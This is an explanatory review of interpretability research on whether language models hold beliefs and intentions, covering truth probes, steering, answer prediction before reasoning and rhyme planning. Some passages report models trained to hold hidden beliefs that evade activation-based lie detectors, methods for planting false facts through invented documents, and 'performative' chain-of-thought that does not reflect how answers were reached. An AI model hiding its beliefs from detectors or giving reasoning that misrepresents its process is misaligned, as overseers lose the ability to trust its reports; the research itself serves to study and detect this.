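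Uniformity means that one decoder works across subjects. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Without uniformity, we couldn't use the probe on questions whose answers we don't know, where it would be most valuable. A model might track truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief signal. Uniformity doesn't rule out signals that merely correlate with truth either, since a signal for "most Westerners believe this" could also work across subjects.

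Use means that the model draws on the signal as it would on a belief. Suppose a model has to say whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing its signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make it recommend the newspaper. But the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing. An honest adviser and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they give opposite answers. So a changed answer shows that the signal affects what the model says, but not that it works as a belief.

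### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Researchers arrived at these conditions after trying to use fewer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, relied on accuracy. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions, then trained probes on a model's activations for five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well on the new topic, which suggested that they had found a pattern that holds across topics. But the probes had three hidden layers, so they could have learned fairly complicated rules of their own.

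Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on coherence and used no labels at all. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. They then subtracted the average activations of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training makes this penalty as small as possible:

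[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Because the formula rewards extreme probabilities however confident the model is, they don't measure how strongly the model believes something.

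Across five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to get the models to imitate the mistakes. This worked on one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%, so the signal did not simply track the answer the model was about to give. But in cases where the signal was right and the answer was wrong, either the signal was not guiding the answer or something else outweighed it.

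In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on the model LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind did worse than chance. Adding other negated sentences to the training data did not solve the problem. On common facts, negation lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

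The unsupervised method achieved a low penalty on pairs of simple sentences and their negations, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers score whichever labelling works better, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. The probes had found a property other than truth that one sentence in each pair had and the other lacked, as the formula requires.

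### A direction that changes the verdict

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that some probes detect whether words belong together. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, for example, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. So they trained probes on statements and their opposites. In their two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

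They also checked that the probes were not just detecting probable text. A language model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", although that word makes the sentence false. On some datasets of such sentences, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

To test use, Marks and Tegmark took the average activations for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and steered the model along the resulting direction. The prompt gave examples of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a new statement for the model to label. They measured the model's leaning as the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and the effect of steering on false statements as

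(leaning after steering − leaning before) / (leaning on true statements − leaning before)

Suppose the model's leaning is 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and steering raises the leaning on false statements to 0.59. Steering has then closed 1.19 of the 1.4 gap, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones. The 13-billion-parameter model also showed an effect of 0.85 when the direction came from sentences about cities and was tested on statements about Spanish words. Steering true statements towards "false" had an effect of 0.97. So the signal generalised to a new subject and influenced the model's verdicts there.

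It is less certain what the direction represents. Another direction, which separates likely from unlikely text, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Likelihood and truth almost always coincide in the Spanish sentences, so steering along either direction could produce the same change. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements. Labeling statements on request is also a much narrower task than deciding whether to recommend an umbrella.

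In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained why negation had caused so much trouble. They found two truth directions. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other reverses when a sentence contains "not". In a simplified version, the activations along the two directions are:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
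| With "not" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Suppose a model represents each sentence with two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is the same, except that its sign flips if the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can rely on either number, because the two are always equal in its training data. If it gives the second twice the weight of the first, it scores true sentences 3 and false ones −3, and so classifies them all correctly. But it scores true sentences with "not" −1 and false ones 1, so it gets all of those wrong. A probe that uses only the first number classifies both kinds of sentence correctly.

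Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to detect lies, with 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones, according to their conference abstract. But a summary of their paper, *Truth is Universal*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists the accuracy on realistic lies as 95%. According to a reply to a reader's question there, the general direction may itself be a combination of other features and could fail on new kinds of text.

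### How far the signal generalises

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction that reverses with "not" is stronger in the early layers, and the general one is stronger by the middle layers. The two are about equally strong at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed. The two-dimensional picture from Bürger and colleagues therefore seems to describe a stage in the computation, after which the signal becomes more uniform.

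However, this uniformity is limited to simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present, but in a different direction.

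The direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Perhaps a model assesses a sentence differently when someone asks whether it is correct than when it is merely reading it. The researchers did not study what the models then output, so their results bear on uniformity but not on use.

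*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in the 16 models it studied. A probe with a single scale may therefore fail to distinguish rejecting a claim from having no view of it.

The hardest test is a model that says the opposite of what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed these by reading the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four of Cooney's lie detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident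 claims about what a model believes.

### Planting a false fact

Another approach is to give a model a belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They put the claim in a prompt, edited the model's weights directly, or trained the model further on tens of thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true.

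They then looked for three signs of belief. A model that believes the claim should apply it in new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should defend the claim when challenged, and its activations for the claim should resemble those for things it knows. Direct editing worked poorly. Prompting and training on documents both made models apply the claim in new tasks. When challenged, for instance by being told to answer "according to what you actually believe", models that had only seen the prompt often dropped the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it unless it was blatantly false.

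Ordinary truth probes largely failed to detect this difference. They classified claims from either source as true, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A truth signal can therefore look much the same whether a model maintains a claim or drops it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues infer that the prompted models never really believed the claim, though a weak belief that the models dropped when challenged would produce the same results.

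In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction in the model's activations that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that distinguished most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. A planted claim can also look different inside the model without the model disbelieving it. The invented documents used to plant the claims contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

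The results can be uneven. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag as something it already knew. They measured how often it acted on a new claim without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The model still abandoned claims when challenged more often than models trained on documents about one claim.

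Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly. After training, these words appeared no more strongly for the false claim than for true ones. This is some evidence that the model was not privately rejecting the claim, and behaviour alone could not have provided it. For claims about the model's own situation, the researchers had only behavioural evidence. They decline to say the model believes these claims, because it may just be going along with what it was told.

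### Believing and going along

Philosophers call going along with a claim "acceptance". In the sense Bratman developed, a person who accepts a claim treats it as settled for practical purposes, whether or not they believe it. A hiker may believe the weather will stay dry and still pack on the assumption that it will rain.

Friedman and Duede object that probes cannot show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Like a belief, an accepted claim influences what a system does, can concern any subject, and must partly fit with what else the system accepts. A signal for acceptance might therefore meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish the two by varying the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. For example, a hiker may accept that it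 will rain when she packs for a week in the mountains, but not when she goes for a walk in the park, even if the forecast is the same.

An experiment could vary evidence and stakes separately. Suppose a model is planning a train journey with a tight connection to the last tram. Across four versions of the prompt, the train is on time either 95% or 60% of the time, and missing the tram means either a pleasant walk or missing a wedding. A researcher trains a truth probe on unrelated material and applies it to "the train will arrive on time". If the signal is a belief, it should change with the punctuality record but not with the stakes, even when higher stakes make the model choose an earlier train. If it changes with the stakes while the record stays the same, it looks more like acceptance.

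The researcher could then swap the signal between versions. If she changes a belief about the train, both the plan and the odds the model gives, when asked, of the train arriving on time should change. Changing what the model accepts for planning should mainly affect the plan. However, the stakes might act as evidence, for instance if people in the training data tend to mention weddings when they have reason to worry about a train. She would need several kinds of stakes to rule this out.

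The same design could help decide between two explanations of the gravity case. The model may have accepted the inverse cube law only for solving problems, or it may have fragmented beliefs, with different tasks calling up different ones. Friedman and Duede note that some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented in this way. Acceptance is the better explanation if raising the stakes within a single kind of task makes the model abandon the law, while fragmentation is better if only a change of task does so.

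Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research task in itself. Their objection is strong against probes tested only on lists of true and false sentences, as all the classic probes were. It is weaker if a researcher compares a probe's readings across situations that differ in evidence and stakes, although the result then depends largely on which situations the researcher chooses.

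### From belief to intention

Uniformity and use have fairly direct counterparts for intention. A decoder for what a model intends should work for recipes as well as trains, and changing the signal should change the model's conduct to match. Researchers could also adapt the tests for planted facts by training a model to pursue some aim, then checking whether the aim shapes tasks that never mention it and survives pressure. But unlike a belief, which should give way to evidence that it is false, an intention should give way to good reasons for doing something else.

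Coherence needs more revision. A traveller should not intend both to take the night train and to spend that night at home. But someone who doesn't intend to go to Vienna need not intend to stay away, because she may not have thought about it. If p⁺ and p⁻ stood for intending to go and intending not to go, both values should be 0 for her, but the formula of Burns and colleagues would give them a penalty of 1. The formula's first term gives the same penalty for intending both with certainty, and its second term then adds to it.

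The accuracy standard for beliefs does not apply to intentions, because intentions have the opposite direction of fit, meaning that an intention is supposed to bring about what it represents rather than match what is already true. A model's intention to recommend the train is not faulty just because the model has not recommended it yet.

Researchers who study intention therefore have no known correct answers to check a decoded signal against. They can label activations by what the model later does, but then any signal that predicts the output will pass, even if it is only a forecast. Or they can tell the model what to aim for and look for a signal of that aim, much as Haynes and colleagues did with people in a scanner. But this method assumes that a language model can form an intention when asked, as those people could, which is the point in question.

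## What does it show that a model's answer can be predicted before it is written?

Probes trained on activations labelled by what a model goes on to write can often predict its response in advance. Some researchers conclude that the model had already planned or decided its answer. Soon and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when they predicted button presses from brain scans, although a slight bias towards one button could have produced the same result. With language models, successful prediction could have further explanations, because of how the models learn and produce text.

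### Six features of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded activations at the end of a prompt and trained probes to predict six features of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals the model would bring into a story
- which of five options the model would choose after a short explanation
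- whether the model's answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct, which they call "answer confidence"
- whether the model would endorse true statements and decline to endorse false ones, which they call "factual consistency"

The study used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. Random guessing would score 25% on the animals, 20% on the five options and 50% on each of the last two features. The probes beat these baselines for both versions. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values for the instruction-trained versions, and more weakly for the raw ones. Probes trained on one set of questions also did better than chance on another, though less well than on the first.

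Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can tell that the answer will be longer than the answer to "What is the capital of Austria?" A program that sees only the prompt, like the one Garg uses, would be a fairer baseline. Dong and colleagues reply, in effect, that the features become readable only after the network has processed the prompt through several layers. This suggests that the network has computed something, but it may only have computed how hard the problem is, which would also predict the number of steps.

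To get more examples, Dong and colleagues recorded activations partway through responses as well as at the end of the prompt. They cut these responses off a few tokens before the revealing word. In one story, the model wrote "a chatty parrot". Activations recorded after "chatty" already contain a strong clue that the animal will be a parrot.

The probes' accuracy at predicting the animal started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. The model could still have picked an animal at the start. We might expect a steadier signal if it had kept that choice in mind throughout, but later positions in the text can look up activations from earlier ones, so the model would not need to copy its choice forward at every token.

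Dong and colleagues count any probe that clearly beats chance as evidence of "response planning", and leave open whether the decoded information influences the response. By that standard, a dinner guest who talks for twenty minutes out of habit would count as having planned the length, because it can be predicted. The instruction-trained models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own responses. A person who plans to write 300 words can normally say so, although a model might have a plan that it cannot report.

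### Prepared for later, or useful now?

Pretraining scores a language model on its prediction of each next token, so it is not obvious why the model's activations should carry information about words much further on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a state that marks a passage as praise of rail travel might help a model choose the word "comfortable" now and the word "train" two sentences later.

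Pre-caching is possible because later positions read the activations of earlier ones. When the network predicts a later token badly, training adjusts how it computes those earlier activations too. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence in what they call myopic training. Later positions could still read the earlier activations, but errors at later positions no longer affected how the network learned to compute those activations. If a myopic network predicts text as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to reach that performance without pre-caching.

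The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually just repeats the current one, but at some positions it must instead give the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard, so it helps to compute and store each number's sine as the number is read, even though that sine is only useful later. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003. The myopic network's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes also found the stored sines in the ordinary network, so networks can learn to prepare for later positions.

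On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better:

| Version of GPT-2 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Cannot use earlier tokens | 5.33 |

In GPT-2, using earlier text reduced the error from 5.33 to 3.28, a drop of 2.05. The myopic version, which does not prepare for later tokens, achieved 1.93 of this drop, or 94%. But in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. Many current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result may be weak evidence about them.

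*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a bigger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. This shows that pre-caching matters for such text, but not that the models plan their stories, because the information stored for later use may be about words already written. For instance, a network may record at each position which token came just before it. If "Anna" appears again, later positions can use these records to find what followed "Anna" last time.

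Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at others where it has no use. A probe may therefore find information about later text at a position where that information isn't needed.

Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains how well probes predict upcoming tokens. They removed features one at a time from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. They then trained a linear predictor of tokens up to about five positions ahead. It relied less on features that mainly affected later tokens than on those that mainly affected the next one. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about the next few words, but an answer that comes after several paragraphs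 of reasoning could depend on different features.

Neither explanation settles whether a signal is an intention. A breadcrumb can represent something still to come. If a model is about to write "owl", representing the owl helps it choose "an" over "a" now. A person's intentions also guide what they are doing at the moment, and they still count as intentions. A pre-cached signal, meanwhile, may only store information for later use, like the stored sines. On theories that derive a state's function from training, pre-caching at least shows that the signal has a function in later text. We would still need to know whether that function is to inform the later text or to bring about a particular outcome.

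### Timing the answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when a model starts to favour its eventual answer. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, four numbers and asked whether the total was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model would be to continue immediately with each verdict:

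δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

This is the log-odds of yes over no. If we consider only these two continuations, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). A δ of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a δ of 2 means 88% for "yes". Zhang and colleagues get δ from the model's own output probabilities, so they need no probe to measure it. They then define three quantities:

- Answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can read the verdict.
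- Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ never switches to the other answer.
- Lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to answer onset.

Suppose the model writes "yes" at token 9, and δ takes these invented values on the way:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
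| δ | 0.5 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 62% | 92% | 27% | 69% | 82% | 93% | 85% | 98% |

δ passes the threshold of 2 at token 2, but this doesn't count because δ favours "no" at token 3. From token 4 onwards δ favours "yes", and it next reaches 2 at token 6. The commitment time is therefore token 6, and the lead is 9 − 6 = 3 tokens. The dip to 1.7 at token 7 makes no difference, because δ still favours "yes".

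If the software always picks the most probable token, the text written so far determines the rest. Stopping the model halfway and letting it continue will then always produce the same answer, so the match doesn't show that the answer was already settled at that point. Restarting the model before its first token would also reproduce the answer, so this test would count every answer as settled before the model wrote anything. If the software drew tokens at random instead, the continuations could differ, and the share that ended in "yes" would be informative.

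The average lead was about 17 tokens in the basic task, 20 with a reworded prompt, and 17 when the verdict was "affirmative" or "negative". It was 31 in a different task, where the model judged whether a + b was greater than c + d. There, the model answered wrongly in 10 of 64 runs, and in 8 of these it had settled on the wrong answer early, by an average of 19 tokens. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to give, even when that answer is wrong.

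The template explains part of the lead. Once the model has written "even" on the fourth line, a reader can tell what the verdict should be, but the text-matching program doesn't detect it until the fifth. With stricter templates, the average lead on the even-or-odd questions fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens. If those templates kept the same fourth line, that is roughly the distance from "even" to "yes", so the verdict may have become fixed only when the model wrote the word that implied it. On the comparison task, however, the lead was still 13.7 tokens with the stricter template, and in the original version δ settled after only about five tokens, when the model had barely begun its first sum. This makes sense because one can often see which of two sums is larger without working them out.

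Zhang and colleagues say a model has committed to an answer when δ does not switch again, which they can know only by looking at the rest of the run. They also tried to detect commitment as it happened, using a rule that accepted the first δ of at least 2 that had kept its sign for up to three tokens. On the even-or-odd questions, this rule was right only about 52% of the time. A reading of "88%" early in a response was therefore weak evidence that the answer was settled, although rules tuned to wait longer did much better. Commitment in Bratman's sense would also have to survive pressure to reconsider, and there was no such pressure in these runs.

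Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to predict δ from activations. When they trained and tested a probe on the same version of the task, its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.93 to 0.96. When they trained it on other versions and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A probe trained on several versions together worked well on all of them, so the versions share information, but a probe trained on one prompt may predict δ poorly on another.

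Finally, they steered the model along a direction that predicted δ. At the strongest setting, 68% of readings moved the intended way, but by an average of only 0.12, whereas δ was typically about 2.6 away from zero. The favoured answer switched in 1.6% of cases, and in a small test none of the written answers changed. The experiment does not show that the decoded signal controls the verdict, though the steering may have been too weak.

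### Answers that come before the reasoning

The five-line template gives the model little room to reason. Several studies from 2026 decoded the answer before a model started writing out longer reasoning, or soon after it started, even though we would expect the reasoning to produce the answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used probes to predict each answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and scored the probes on the ranking measure that Poulis and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. The scores were at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles. Written reasoning also helped most on the logic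 puzzles, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. It seems the models often worked out these answers while writing.

Cox and colleagues then tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with "...", at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. Probes could predict the original answers to those questions almost perfectly. A signal can therefore predict very accurately the answer a model will give when its reasoning isn't altered, even if a bad argument easily changes that answer. An intention should sometimes change in response to argument too, but a person who had made up her mind would probably notice some of the mistakes.

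Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering equally far in random directions. One steered model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. So the direction can influence both the answer and the argument for it. But Cox and colleagues steered at every token of the response, so their results don't show that the state before the reasoning normally determines the answer. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, neither kind of steering changed many answers.

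Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used probes that combine information from all the reasoning so far and learn which tokens to weight most. They also interrupted the models to ask for an answer, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had indicated one. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes and the interruptions revealed the final answer well before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually, which suggests that the models were using the reasoning to reach their answers.

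In 215 of 522 runs on the easier questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from the start and never dropped below that. In one of these runs, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Stopping the model once the probe reached 95% cut token use on the easier questions by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the model mostly didn't need the remaining reasoning to answer correctly.

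A high probe reading could still change. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for one answer while the model was reasoning about an old version of the language. When the model corrected the version to Python 3, both the text and the probe switched answers. This looks more like correcting a belief than dropping an intention, though a person might also drop an intention for a good reason. Most of these questions have a correct answer, and a model that believes the answer is B will normally answer B. We don't need to suppose that it also formed an early intention to do so.

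Calling a tool is a better test, because it is an action rather than a statement of fact. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two reasoning models requests and descriptions of tools, such as a function that sets the volume. Before a model wrote any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 on the ranking measure that Cox and colleagues used. Accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. But some prompts listed no tools, and others listed only tools that did not fit the request, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available.

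Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and whether the steering was towards or away from a call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model replied that it could not play music. The steered model wrote out reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so, which did nothing to get the song played. The steering seems to have given the model an urge to use a tool, whereas a person who intends to use a tool normally has some purpose for it.

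### The next word or the final answer?

A probe that seems to predict a model's final answer may also just be predicting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model considers several candidates before choosing one. They used activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it had not yet named the right one but later chose it. One probe predicted the next candidate the model would name with 97% accuracy, compared with 23% for guessing. Another probe predicted the final answer from the same activations with 22% accuracy, compared with 19% for guessing.

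The final answer could be decoded reliably only just before the model wrote it. In the model's conclusion, decoding accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who took only the last reading might mistake a signal that mostly reflects the next word for a decision.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues took a model's activations from just before it named one candidate and copied them to a point where it was about to name another. The model then named the first candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. So a signal can strongly affect the next word while barely affecting the final answer.

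This doesn't account for every early prediction. Han and colleagues also tested a different model on exam questions, using the kind of probe that Boppana and colleagues had used. The final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. The model, the task and the probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues cannot tell which of them reversed the result. Researchers who claim to have decoded a coming answer can still use their method to check whether the same activations predict the next mention better than the final answer.

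### Disposition, forecast or intention

A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, and we can predict that it will, but it doesn't intend to. A disposition is just a tendency to do something under certain conditions, while a forecast represents what is going to happen.

A disposition is enough to explain what Zhang and colleagues measured. By definition, δ compares how likely the model would be to give each verdict if it answered now, so δ could settle early even if nothing in the network represented the verdict. A disposition is also enough to explain most of the features that Dong and colleagues decoded. A model can tend to write long answers, or to get medical questions wrong, without representing the length or the mistake. If it does represent them, a forecast and an intention would explain the results equally well.

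The steering results of Cox and colleagues and of Esakkiraja and colleagues could come from either a forecast or an intention. They are harder to explain with a forecast that has no effect on anything, but forecasts in language models do have effects. A person can predict that she will give in to her sister without this making her do it, whereas a language model's predictions become its text. If steering strengthens a forecast that the text will contain a tool call, a tool call becomes more likely.

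A researcher could test whether a signal is a forecast or an intention by seeing what happens when the expected action is blocked. Suppose the signal for a tool call is strong, and a message then reports that the tool has stopped working but that another would do the same job. If the signal is a forecast, it should weaken if failed tools usually lead to an apology in the training data. If it is an intention to get the job done, the model should switch to the second tool, even where an apology would be more usual. The researcher would also have to check that removing the signal prevents the switch, because a general habit of following instructions could produce the same behaviour.

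## Do language models form plans that have the marks of intention?

If a signal for a coming word is part of a plan, it should also affect the words before that one. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for this effect. A poet who needs a rhyme can write most of the line and then find a suitable word, or she can choose the word first and write a line that leads to it.

### "Rabbit" before the line begins

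*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line.

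They found these signals with a replacement model, a second network that imitates part of the language model. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The replacement model replaces these neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as rabbits. Researchers can then trace which features promote which others. Here the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" feature later promoted the last word.

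The replacement model leaves some of Claude's activity unexplained and does not imitate the attention layers, which move information from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat what they trace in it as hypotheses, which they test by changing the strength of the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, injecting "green" had an effect only at the line break.

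The "rabbit" signal also affected the words leading up to the ending. It promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable, and suppressing it removed the comparison. When the signal was injected in other poems, the model reached "rabbit" in different ways. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote about light on the path of a lone white rabbit, and after one about boxes of books, it described pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The signal therefore meets Ward's standard for representing an outcome, since it can bring about the same ending through different behaviour.

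It is less clear that the signal serves a further end, such as making a rhyme. A poet who chose a word for its rhyme would drop it on noticing that it didn't rhyme. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" led the model to write "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme. The injected signal may, however, have been stronger than any signal the model produces by itself.

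Lindsey and colleagues found signals for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the replacement model may lack features for the planned words, or the language model may not always plan. They report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Their experiment is good evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, but not that it usually does.

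### Steering rhymes without a replacement model

Training a replacement model is expensive, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 publicly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Then they added the result to the model's activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without this change. The exceptions were models that already rhymed badly.

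Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme by showing each model only its own second line, without the last word. In one example, a model had followed a line about a reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model often completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word without seeing the first line, the words already point towards the rhyme. All the models completed their own lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering, such as one about the brick house that ended in "sun and rain" when the model was steered towards "-ain", pointed towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines pointed towards theirs.

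Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In every model, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article before it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and begins at a billion parameters.

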